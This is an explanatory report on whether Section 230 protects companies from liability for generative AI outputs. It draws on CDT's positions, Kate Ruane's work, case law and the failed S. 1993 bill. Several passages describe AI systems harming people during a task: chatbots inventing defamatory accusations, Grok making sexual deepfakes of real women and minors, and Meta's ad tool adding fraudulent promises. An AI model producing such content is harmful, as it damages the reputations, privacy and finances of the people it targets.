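# Kate Ruane and the Center for Democracy & Technology on Section 230 and generative AI outputs

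## What Section 230 protects, and who Kate Ruane and CDT are

Section 230 (47 U.S.C. § 230) is the United States law that protects websites, apps and other online services from liability for most of what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, when these services were mostly bulletin boards. Since 2023, lawmakers, legal scholars and advocacy groups have disagreed about whether it also covers the text and images that generative AI systems produce. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on online free expression and privacy, has taken part in that debate. Kate Ruane directs its Free Expression Project.

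If someone asks a chatbot about a neighbor and it falsely answers that the neighbor once pleaded guilty to fraud, the neighbor might sue the company behind the chatbot for defamation, the legal claim for a false statement that harms a person's reputation. If Section 230 applies, the company can defeat the suit even though the statement was false. Otherwise, the neighbor must still prove the claim.

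The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research agency, describes two real suits that come close to this in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A radio host sued OpenAI in June 2023, alleging that ChatGPT had defamed him. Another man sued Microsoft because an AI summary in its Bing search engine had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. At the end of 2023, neither company had raised Section 230 as a defense, and no court had decided whether the law covers generative AI output.

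### The sentence at the center of the law

Section 230(c)(1) is the protection that matters most for the neighbor's suit. It bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." Ruane explained this provision to Congress in 2018, when she was an attorney at the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Her guide, *How Broad A Shield*, sets out the test that courts had drawn from it. Under that test, the protection applies only if the defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the claim rests on information that someone else provided, and the claim treats the defendant as that information's publisher or speaker.

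The term "interactive computer service" covers any service through which many users can reach a computer server. Courts have applied it to internet access companies, web hosts, search engines, message boards and many kinds of online platform. The defendants are more varied than the debate about large social networks would suggest. In *Statement of Daphne Keller*, her testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Keller (2026) mentioned newspapers, universities, libraries, employers and bloggers. Section 230 gives users the same protection as providers, so it can also help a person who passes on what somebody else wrote. A chatbot that the public reaches over the internet would seem to fit the definition easily, so this point is unlikely to decide the neighbor's suit.

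The words "publisher or speaker" come from older defamation law, under which a newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter can be liable along with the reader because it chose to print the letter. Section 230 removes that kind of liability for online services. Courts therefore ask whether a claim is based on the defendant doing what publishers do, such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw content.

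Some claims concern a product's design. Farid Johnson (2026), in *Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson*, gave the same Senate committee the example of *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which bereaved parents sued the company behind Snapchat over a "Speed Filter" that they said encouraged users to drive too fast. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the appeals court revived it because the parents' complaint was about the company's own design and not anything a user had posted. The neighbor's complaint is more traditional because it is about the meaning of some words and the harm they did.

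The word "another" limits Section 230's protection to information that someone else provided. The statute defines an information content provider as any person or organization that is responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing online information. If a diner posts a false review of a restaurant, the diner is the information content provider, not the review site, but if the site's own staff write the review, the site is the provider and has no immunity for it. Because the definition includes those responsible "in part," a site can lose its protection without being the sole or main author. It can lose protection for one item while keeping it for everything else on its pages.

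A chatbot's answer depends on the user who typed the prompt, the many people whose writing went into the training data, and the company that built and runs the system. To sort out shared responsibility, courts usually apply a "material contribution" test, asking whether the defendant helped make the content unlawful. The central legal question about Section 230 and AI is how that test would apply to a generated sentence.

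### Taking content down, and the exceptions

Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects services and users who, in good faith, restrict access to material they consider objectionable, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains. Sites often invoke this provision when people sue over deleted posts. It gives a chatbot company little help against the neighbor, who objects to something the chatbot displayed.

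The two protections address a problem that two court decisions created in the 1990s. *Cubby v. CompuServe* and *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* considered whether early online services were liable when their users defamed someone. As Farid Johnson explained, the rulings together suggested that the more a service curated its users' posts, the more liability it took on. A cautious company could leave everything up or take down anything that might provoke a lawsuit, a choice lawyers call the moderator's dilemma. Congress wanted services to be able to set and enforce rules without becoming liable for every post they missed.

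Ruane's 2018 guide lists exceptions to Section 230 for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 and similar state laws. Federal prosecutors can therefore charge a website under the sex trafficking statute if they can prove the elements of the crime, including the required state of mind. When Ruane wrote, Congress was considering bills that would also open services to many civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. One of them became law later in 2018, and Keller counts trafficking and prostitution among the claims that Section 230 no longer blocks. Defamation has no such exception, so whether Section 230 protects a company against the neighbor's claim depends on the wording of (c)(1).

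If the company loses that argument, the case goes forward, but the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. The First Amendment also limits liability. Keller and Farid Johnson both reminded senators that, whatever Congress does with Section 230, the amendment protects most hateful or misleading speech from government punishment. Defamation is one of the narrow categories of speech it leaves open to liability.

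### Why early dismissal matters

American lawsuits become expensive after their opening stage. A defendant can first ask the judge to dismiss the case on the complaint alone. If the judge refuses, each side demands documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath, which can take years. That evidence is usually needed to decide whether a statement was false or how careless the defendant was. But it is often clear from the complaint whether a user wrote the statement, so Section 230 can let a judge end the case at the start.

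For a service that hosts millions of posts, the cost of winning lawsuits can matter as much as the risk of losing them. Any post could prompt a lawsuit, and the service cannot investigate every accusation in advance. Section 230 does not apply to copyright law, so copyright suits give some idea of what happens without the immunity. Keller compared two video sites, Veoh and YouTube, which offered very similar services and faced similar copyright suits. Both won on nearly identical grounds, but YouTube survived more than $100 million in legal fees, while Veoh went bankrupt during the litigation. A third site, Vimeo, spent well over a decade in litigation about whether its moderators had seen infringing videos and failed to remove them, even though moderation is what Section 230 was supposed to encourage.

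Keller was a lawyer at Google for ten years before moving to Stanford, and her testimony defended the law. One bankruptcy is weak evidence about a whole industry. Still, the comparison is unusually close, and it supports her point that small companies need the protection more than large ones. She put an early-stage startup's average total monthly budget at $55,000, which would not pay for much litigation.

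Section 230 decides fewer cases than its reputation might suggest. Keller cited a study of cases in which platforms had raised it as a defense. Courts relied mainly on Section 230 in 42% of them, and in another 28% they found the plaintiff's claim invalid without needing to consider it. Platforms would win suits of that second kind without the immunity, but it lets them do so faster and more cheaply.

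In *section 230*, a running collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon see this early exit from lawsuits as the law's true benefit. They therefore object to an August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that Section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued.

### The Center for Democracy & Technology

CDT has worked on internet policy since the 1990s. It lobbies legislators and regulators and files court briefs. It lists "limits on intermediary liability for user-generated content" among the protections for online speech it supports. An intermediary here is a service that carries other people's words.

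The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) made its fullest statement on Section 230 from this period in a brief it filed in the Supreme Court in January 2023, with six technologists who study recommendation algorithms. In the case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, the plaintiffs argued that Google had violated the Anti-Terrorism Act by recommending videos from the terrorist group ISIS to YouTube users. They accepted that Section 230 protects a site from liability for displaying such videos, but argued that recommending them was a separate act. CDT took Google's side. According to a note in the brief, nobody except CDT, the technologists and their lawyers had paid for it.

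CDT's main argument was a technical one. It argued that any service with more content than it can show at once has to select and order it, which is already a kind of recommendation. Newspaper editors do the same when they put one story on page A1 and another on A26. A search engine that didn't rank its results would be nearly useless. CDT predicted that if courts imposed liability for ranking, services would protect themselves by excluding whole categories of speech or relying more on automated filters, which make mistakes. Caitlin Vogus, then deputy director of the Free Expression Project, gave the same warning in Tech Policy Press' *Gonzalez v. Google*, where she called Section 230 "a vital law for protecting speech on the Internet."

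In the brief, CDT accepted that a service loses its immunity when it even partly creates or develops the unlawful content, and noted that data protection and antitrust law would still apply to the service. In a footnote, the part of the brief closest to the question about AI, CDT distinguished the recommendation implied by a ranking from a provider's own speech, such as a video review that the provider makes itself. CDT wrote that a provider's own speech falls outside (c)(1) because it does not come from "another" information content provider. However, the brief was about the ranking of other people's posts, so it does not settle how CDT would classify a paragraph generated by AI.

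As of December 2023, the Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230, according to the Congressional Research Service. Vogus had expected the Court to do so for the first time in *Gonzalez*, but it did not.

### Kate Ruane

Ruane's name is not on the *Gonzalez* brief, which lists Vogus and three other CDT staff members as counsel. Her work on Section 230 began earlier, at CRS. She spent 11 years there as a legislative attorney and was an expert on the First Amendment's free speech clause, according to *Kathleen Ruane*, a short biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center. She signed the 2018 guide as Kathleen Ann Ruane. The guide is good evidence that she knows the statute well, but it gives little evidence of her opinion of the law because CRS does not take sides. The guide reports both the view that the law protects free expression and the view that it shelters criminals.

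Ruane first made her views public as senior legislative counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In *Dear Congress Platform Accountability Should Not Threaten Online Expression*, she wrote that lawmakers' wish to hold platforms accountable was understandable and that the ACLU shared it. She favored strong privacy laws, and wanted platforms to be open about their moderation and give users a meaningful way to have decisions reviewed. But she urged Congress to be skeptical of using Section 230 to hold platforms accountable, because the law "protects people's ability to create, communicate, and build community online." In March 2021 she spoke at an online event about the law. Common Dreams' *Groups Urge Lawmakers Against Gutting of Section 230* (2021) reported that Democrats had several reform bills in Congress at the time and some Republicans wanted to scrap the law entirely.

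In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. In December 2025, Senator Dick Durbin's office announced a bill to repeal all of Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment (*Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025).

Ruane has also worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and at PEN America, a writers' organization that defends free expression, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kate Ruane*. Her subjects at CDT include Section 230, online privacy, harassment and the protection of children online, according to *Kate Ruane*, a biography from ITIF, a technology policy institute. She was still CDT's director for free expression on September 22, 2026, according to the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's (2026) listing for a panel that day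 on AI and speech in a House office building.

On that panel she was discussing the First Amendment, not Section 230, but her answer touched on the neighbor's problem. "Robots don't have First Amendment rights," she said. In her view, the people who use chatbots do, and so do the companies that develop and deploy them. She added that First Amendment protection has never been absolute, and that a chatbot whose answers lead to harm could give rise to liability. She asked who would then be responsible: the company that made the chatbot, the one that deployed it, or perhaps a third that designed its safety policies. She called these open questions.

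## Whether an AI output counts as the company's own content

A search found no direct statement by Ruane on whether Section 230 covers AI outputs. In 2023 CDT signed a coalition letter opposing S. 1993, whose signers treated the question as unsettled and took no side. CDT also co-hosted a 2025 conference on online speech where a panel discussed the question. Sherman (2025) reports in *Future of Speech Online* that experts there said protection for a chatbot depends on the case. The expert she quotes, Ashkhen Kazaryan, works at a free speech center at Vanderbilt University, so her remarks are not evidence of CDT's own view.

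The signers' caution is consistent with the case law. Courts ask who supplied the unlawful part of the content, and with generative AI the answer can vary from one output to the next.

### The material contribution test

The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who needed them, and the plaintiffs accused it of housing discrimination. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the site made users disclose protected characteristics in a drop-down menu before they could use the service. Its search and email systems then limited the listings people saw by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. The court held that these systems materially contributed to the alleged discrimination, so the site had no immunity for them. The site kept its immunity for an open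 text box where users could describe the roommate they wanted, because the box itself added nothing unlawful, even if some descriptions helped people discriminate.

The Congressional Research Service describes two other appeals court decisions that show how the test works when a company handles other people's information. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google search result wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had made small edits to text from other sites, such as removing spaces, and the court held that these edits did not contribute to the alleged defamation. *FTC v. Accusearch* shows that a company can be responsible for information it did not write. The court denied immunity to a website that sold confidential telephone records, because the site had paid other people to obtain them and publishing them was the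 illegal act.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short profile of a neighbor and tells it that she pleaded guilty to fraud, which the user knows is false. The chatbot could defame her in several ways.

A chatbot might repeat a user's lie: "She pleaded guilty to fraud." The chatbot would have written only the sentence around the unlawful part, which came from the user. This is similar to the text box on Roommates.com.

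It might instead find a blog post that accuses her of stealing from a charity, and quote the accusation word for word, with a link. Here the blogger supplied the unlawful part. A search engine that displayed the same passage would have immunity.

A third possibility is a faulty summary. The chatbot finds an accurate news story about a woman with the same name who went to prison, and some accurate pages about the neighbor, and combines them as if they described one person. Nobody who wrote those pages accused the neighbor of anything, so the false connection came from the chatbot. The plaintiff in the Bing lawsuit says this happened to him. *O'Kroley* complicates the comparison, since the search result in that case also allegedly gave a false impression using other people's words. But Google had barely altered those words, while a summary puts them into new sentences.

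Finally, the chatbot might invent an accusation that neither the user nor any web page had made, such as that the neighbor lost her nursing license for stealing drugs. Engineers call this a hallucination. A chatbot is not a person or organization, so if its output has an information content provider, the obvious candidate is the company that built or runs it.

### The arguments over immunity

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House, both think it does not shield companies from liability for what their chatbots say. In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots*, an interviewer asked Cox about a false story for which ChatGPT had cited a Washington Post article. "Section 230 clearly would not protect that, in my view," Cox said. He added that many existing laws would penalize developers whose inventions cause harm, and that he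 did not want the technology to disappear. Wyden, now a senator, told Gizmodo that the law does not protect chatbots like Grok, which is owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Their views are informed, but courts interpret the words Congress enacted and need not follow what the drafters say decades later.

In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023), technology policy scholar Matt Perault pointed out that a chatbot drafts text when a user asks for it and develops text to summarize search results. Because Section 230 gives a company no immunity for content it develops even in part, he predicted that courts would treat the company as a co-creator of the output.

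Justice Neil Gorsuch expressed a similar view at the oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. He said AI can now generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content, and suggested that Section 230 does not protect such material. He said this while setting up a question about recommendations, and a justice's remarks at argument have no legal force.

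Jess Miers answered Perault in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that third parties drive everything ChatGPT does, because it responds to a user's prompt and draws on information that other people put online. On this view, it resembles a search engine, which also uses an algorithm to turn a query and other people's pages into a result. Autocomplete is a closer comparison, because it too predicts words. Two federal trial courts have held that search engines are immune for suggested search terms, reasoning that a suggestion shows only that other people have connected a name with a term. Miers was then at Chamber of Progress, a tech policy group, and had worked on liability policy at Google. She told Tech Policy Press that the group's tech company partners get no vote on its positions.

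The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, would decide the question case by case. In its one-page paper *Generative AI and Section 230* (February 2026), EFF argues that a company has immunity when its AI "simply aggregates existing information," even if the result is defamatory, because someone else had already published that information. The company has no immunity if the AI fabricates harmful content. EFF concedes that many outputs blend the user's input with the AI's, and wants courts to work through these cases before Congress legislates. Kazaryan drew much the same distinction at the 2025 conference. She thought a chatbot's response might be protected if it copied paragraphs from five websites, but probably not if it was completely new.

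The table extends each position to the four answers, including some that its supporters may not have discussed.

| The chatbot's answer | Source of the unlawful part | No immunity | Immunity | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's lie | The user | Uncertain | Immune | Immune |
| Quotes a web page | The page's author | Uncertain | Immune | Immune |
| Summarizes several pages wrongly | The chatbot, using accurate pages | Not immune | Immune | Disputed |
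| Invents an accusation | The chatbot | Not immune | Immune | Not immune |

Miers's argument is weakest for the invented accusation. The user gave the neighbor's name but didn't mention a nursing license, and the autocomplete rulings don't help Miers because nobody had connected the neighbor with stolen drugs. Miers's side can still argue that a language model is a neutral tool, since the same process produces both lawful and unlawful sentences. But it is then hard to identify another provider that supplied the accusation.

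The argument against immunity can also go too far. If composing a sentence were enough to lose protection, a chatbot's maker could be sued for accurately quoting a blog when a search engine would be protected. Hiroki reported from a panel discussion that Miers has since warned that a blanket rule against AI could also affect how sites rank, sort and edit other people's posts. Cox's example was a hallucination, so his answer doesn't commit him to a blanket rule.

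EFF's approach follows the material contribution test most closely, but its two categories don't settle the case of the faulty summary, because the chatbot both aggregates existing information and produces a falsehood. The neighbor has the better argument here, because the false connection makes the summary unlawful and none of the pages contained it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives when AI extracts quotes or snippets, but that chatbots write new text that looks "far more like authored speech." A German court reached a similar conclusion on almost the same facts. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, had confused two Munich publishers with disreputable companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. According to a July 2026 post in Techdirt's *liability* collection, the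 court treated the overview as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. Germany has no Section 230, so the ruling only shows how a judge might see such a summary.

### Where the courts stand

Fortune reported in October 2025 that no court had yet ruled on the question. But on March 24, 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a federal trial court in California refused to give Meta immunity for advertisements that its generative AI had allegedly helped to write. The plaintiffs had bought nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company after seeing advertisements for investment groups on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that rewrites advertisers' text and alters their images.

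Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, in a ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). He relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. Some results repeated that phrase, while others added new promises, including "steady weekly income with our proven system." Seeborg wrote that the scammers may have provided the inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

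This reasoning would help the neighbor if the chatbot invented an accusation, and probably if it merged her with someone else. It would help her much less if the chatbot repeated the user's lie, because Seeborg focused on the words the user had not supplied. Law professor Eric Goldman offers a similar reading in his 2026 blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, where he says that new material loses protection but verbatim copying may keep it.

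On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which arose from the same kind of scam, because Section 230 barred the claims. The plaintiffs had alleged that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, but not that its AI helped write them. The two rulings are the clearest illustration so far of the difference between distributing content and generating it.

*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. Other courts don't have to follow it, and Seeborg had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he never found that Meta's AI had written the fraudulent advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026), lawyers who called the ruling unprecedented, thought Meta had a good argument for immunity because the tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. They also noted that Seeborg could have stopped at finding a material contribution. By describing the text as Meta's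 own creation, he may have made some claims easier to prove. A company that helps someone else deceive customers is usually liable only if it knew about the deception, but the creator of a false advertisement can sometimes be liable without knowing it was false.

In June, Seeborg dismissed the case under a 1998 law that blocks many state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to create the advertisements. Meta argued that, if so, the suit was about its own false statements and the 1998 law applied, and Seeborg agreed. Another judge in the same district followed this reasoning in two similar suits in July.

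The earlier decisions give less guidance. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the same district court let a businessman sue over scam advertisements that used his likeness, because the parties disagreed about how much Meta's tools had shaped them. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), it held that a site keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 survey of these cases by the law firm Crowell, still described immunity for the outputs of recent generative AI products as unsettled in the courts. No appeals court appears to have settled the issue since.

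In *Starbuck v. Google*, the closest case to the neighbor's, conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. A Delaware judge let his defamation suit proceed on July 24, 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. The article does not mention Section 230, so the ruling is not evidence that a court has rejected that defense for chatbots.

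Meta is the clearest example of a company that has claimed immunity for generative AI, in its case for advertising tools. OpenAI and Microsoft had not claimed it by the end of 2023, and Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, reportedly had not by October 2025. A company may hold back for tactical reasons, such as having other, stronger defenses or wanting to avoid an unfavorable precedent. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

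### The suits over Grok's sexual images

Lawsuits against xAI may test whether AI-generated images count as the company's own content. Around the start of 2026, users of X were asking Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualized images. In January, a woman who had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself filed a proposed class action in California. She says that by the day after she posted it, Grok had used the photograph to make a deepfake, a realistic fake image. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the complaint alleges that xAI did little to prevent such images and, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data. The claims include negligence, defamation and defective design.

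Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, has sued xAI separately. According to The Journal's *Her Client Was Deepfaked. She Says xAI Is to Blame* (2026), her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, argues that Grok itself generates the images and that xAI should be liable for it as a defective product. This gives her two ways around Section 230. If Grok made the image, the content did not come from "another" provider. And if the claim concerns the product's design, as in *Lemmon v. Snap*, it may not treat xAI as a publisher.

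The material contribution test is harder to apply to Grok's sexual images than to an accusation a chatbot invents, because the user asks for what makes the image unlawful. xAI could compare this to a chatbot repeating a user's lie. The comparison is imperfect because the user supplies an ordinary photograph and an instruction, while Grok produces the sexual image that causes the harm. Responsibility can also be shared, so blaming the user would not necessarily clear xAI.

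Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified their case as a possible test of Section 230. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a later proposed class action, which also alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it has already produced. Proving that would strengthen the plaintiffs' argument that xAI helped to develop the content.

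Much of the litigation so far has been about where the cases should be heard. xAI asked the federal court in San José to halt the January class action while it sought a transfer to Texas, KQED reported in *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In New York, a judge declined in July to delay the transfer of another Grok suit to Texas, according to *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). Neither decision concerned Section 230, and press coverage does not make clear whether xAI has raised it as a defense.

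## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the objections CDT signed

Courts may take years to decide who is responsible for what an AI system writes, but Congress could settle the question sooner by amending Section 230. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced a bill to do so, S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. CDT opposed the bill in a joint letter that December.

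### What the bill would have changed

*S. 1993* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would make two additions to Section 230. The first is an exception under which nothing in Section 230, apart from (c)(2)(A), would limit a civil claim or criminal charge against the provider of an interactive computer service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The second defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

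The exception covers federal and state law. Section 230 already doesn't limit federal criminal law, so the practical change would come in civil suits and state prosecutions. The bill creates no new crime or right to sue, so the neighbor would still have to prove defamation. But the company would lose its immunity for any answer the chatbot gave about her, even one that accurately quoted someone else's blog and linked to it.

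Only providers would lose protection, so a person who reposted the chatbot's answer could still invoke (c)(1). The bill also keeps (c)(2)(A), which protects the removal of material in good faith.

### The sponsors' case and the blocked vote

Hawley and Blumenthal saw the bill as a chance to avoid repeating with AI the mistake they thought Congress had made with social media. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), an announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, used deepfakes as its main example, since they can ruin people's lives over things they never said or did. "Victims deserve their day in court," Hawley said. Blumenthal wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their decisions when developing products. The announcement described the bill both as a clarification and a clause that "strips immunity from AI companies." Those descriptions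 are hard to reconcile, because a company can only lose immunity it already has.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which had not considered it by December. Senator Josh Hawley then planned to "hotline" it, a procedure in which Senate leaders ask every senator's office whether anyone objects to passing a bill without a recorded vote. The coalition sent its letter to the Senate's two party leaders on December 11. Two days later, Hawley asked on the Senate floor for unanimous consent to pass the bill. *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from his office, quotes him as saying it would let parents go to court on the "same terms as anybody else."

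A single objection defeats such a request, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. No other senator did so on the floor, according to Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023). Cruz agreed with Hawley that Section 230 is too broad. But he preferred to reform the law, pointed out that no committee had considered the bill, and argued that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). The coalition had also complained of haste and harm to innovation, but that doesn't show that its letter influenced Cruz. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the bill as dead.

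### The letter's objections

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, organized the letter. The copy that R Street Institute (2023) published lists ten signatories, including CDT, EFF and the ACLU, while TechFreedom's release lists thirteen. Ruane's name does not appear on it, so the letter is evidence of CDT's position and not of her own reasoning.

The signers mainly objected that the bill covers too much. They argued that because the definition depends on what a system is capable of generating, it includes predictive text, autocorrect and perhaps grammar checkers. A social network that offered predictive text could then face liability for all its users' posts. It could not protect itself by tracking which posts its tools had helped to write, because users can save AI text and post it later. The signers thought sites would have to choose between giving up generative AI and risking liability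 for everything they host.

Autocorrect is one of the weaker examples, since it hardly produces "novel" text when it fixes a misspelled word. The bill also joins its list of media with "and," so a company could argue that a tool that generates only text falls outside the definition. But a court would probably reject that reading, because it would also exclude text-only chatbots, which the sponsors plainly wanted to cover.

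The claim about liability for every post is harder to defend, because the bill removes immunity only when the conduct behind a legal claim involves the service's AI. If someone types a defamatory post and ignores the suggested words, the suit is about hosting that post, and a judge could reasonably find that the AI played no part. But if the writer accepts one suggestion, such as the word "yesterday," predictive text has helped write the post, even though it added nothing defamatory, and the bill sets no minimum contribution. The signers therefore overstated the risk for posts written without AI, but they were right that the bill could reach tools that added nothing unlawful.

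Such distinctions would also be hard to draw early in a lawsuit. The signers warned that plaintiffs could avoid early dismissal by plausibly alleging that generative AI was somehow involved, then press for a settlement even if their claims had no merit. A plaintiff can already defeat immunity by alleging that a service materially contributed to unlawful content, but that requires more than alleging that an AI tool was involved.

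The objection about content moderation follows from a plain reading of the bill. If a service uses a generative model to decide that a post breaks its rules, and the author sues over the removal, the conduct at issue clearly involves the service's use of AI. The service would lose the protection of (c)(1), which the signers say courts use to dismiss most suits over moderation. It could still rely on (c)(2)(A), but it would have to show good faith, which usually depends on evidence that a judge does not have at the start of a case. The signers also asked how anyone could establish an AI's good faith. That seems less of an obstacle, since a court could examine the motives of the company that chose and instructed the model.

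The signers suspected that the sponsors might want more lawsuits over removed posts. Hawley's floor speech gives the suspicion some support, because he accused large technology companies of censoring people they dislike. If such lawsuits were part of his purpose, better drafting would not have satisfied him.

### State laws against disfavored speech

Section 230 currently blocks state laws that conflict with it. The signers feared that S. 1993 would let states punish services for carrying speech that state officials dislike. Their example was a Texas House bill, introduced in March 2023, that would have made it a crime to provide "information on how to obtain an abortion-inducing drug" and let people sue services that allowed Texans to reach such material. They argued that Section 230 would have prevented Texas from enforcing the bill, but that under S. 1993 the state could have enforced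 it against any service that offered generative AI tools or used them to moderate posts.

The example has the same weakness as the claim about predictive text, since a service's AI may have played no part in a user's post about abortion pills. The example would be stronger if a Texan asked a chatbot how to obtain the drug and the chatbot answered. The company's AI would then have supplied the forbidden information, and S. 1993 would remove any immunity the company had. The First Amendment might still defeat the prosecution, but the company would have to litigate that defense.

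### The musician and the toolmaker

The signers also argued that the bill would move liability from wrongdoers to the companies whose tools they use. In their example, a musician writes libelous lyrics about someone and uses an online production tool to generate a voice that sings them. That person then sues the tool's provider.

Under current law, the provider would have a good claim to immunity because the musician supplied the lies and the synthetic voice added nothing false. This resembles the open text box in *Roommates.com*. Under S. 1993, the provider would lose its immunity because its generative AI was used to make the song. It might still win by showing that it did not know about the lies and was not careless, but probably only after a longer and costlier case.

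The signers added that the provider could lose immunity just because its tool could have generated the vocals, even if it had not. That is plausible if the musician sang the song and used the tool to adjust the sound, since the AI still helped produce the recording. If the musician only uploaded a finished song to a site that also offered an AI tool, the provider would have a much better argument that the claim did not involve AI.

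The signers thought the bill could even protect the wrongdoer. If Section 230 does cover AI output, they argued, someone who manipulated ChatGPT into defaming a person could repost the answer with immunity while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. This seems doubtful, because a user who deliberately gets ChatGPT to defame someone is at least partly responsible for creating the statement and so would have no immunity. The objection is stronger when the person reposting the answer had no part in producing it, but Section 230 already protects people who pass on what others have written.

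### Objections to the drafting and to the aim

The coalition's members agreed that S. 1993 was a bad bill but disagreed about what the law should be. The R Street Institute, another signatory, called removing Section 230 protections from generative AI one of the most dangerous ideas for regulating the technology in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*. EFF, by contrast, argued in a later paper that fabrications should not receive immunity. CDT's signature is compatible with either view. The signers asked for "nuanced, precise legislation" but did not propose any text.

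Industry groups made many of the same objections. When the bill appeared, NetChoice's *Lawmakers’ Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation* warned of harm to autocorrect, recommendations and search engines. In December, CCIA, another technology trade group, objected to the rushed procedure and said the bill could immunize bad actors. These groups had a commercial interest in the outcome, but readers can check their points about the wording against the bill's text.

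Imagining a narrower clause is one way to separate the bill's drafting from its aim. Such a clause might provide that (c)(1) does not protect a company from a claim to the extent that the company's own generative AI contributed what makes the content unlawful. The table applies this wording to the musician's song.

| What the provider's AI did | Immunity under S. 1993 | Immunity under the narrower clause |
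|---|---|---|
| Invented the false accusation in the lyrics | No | No |
| Sang lies that the musician wrote | No | Yes |
| Adjusted the sound of the recording | Probably not | Yes |
| Nothing, because the musician uploaded a finished song | Disputed | Yes |

The narrower clause would address most of the objection to the bill's breadth. A social network would no longer lose its immunity because a predictive text tool suggested "yesterday" or because it used a model that only decided which posts to remove. Weak lawsuits would be easier to dismiss because plaintiffs would have to connect the AI with the unlawful part of the content. Plaintiffs could still falsely allege that connection, so the clause would not prevent every expensive case.

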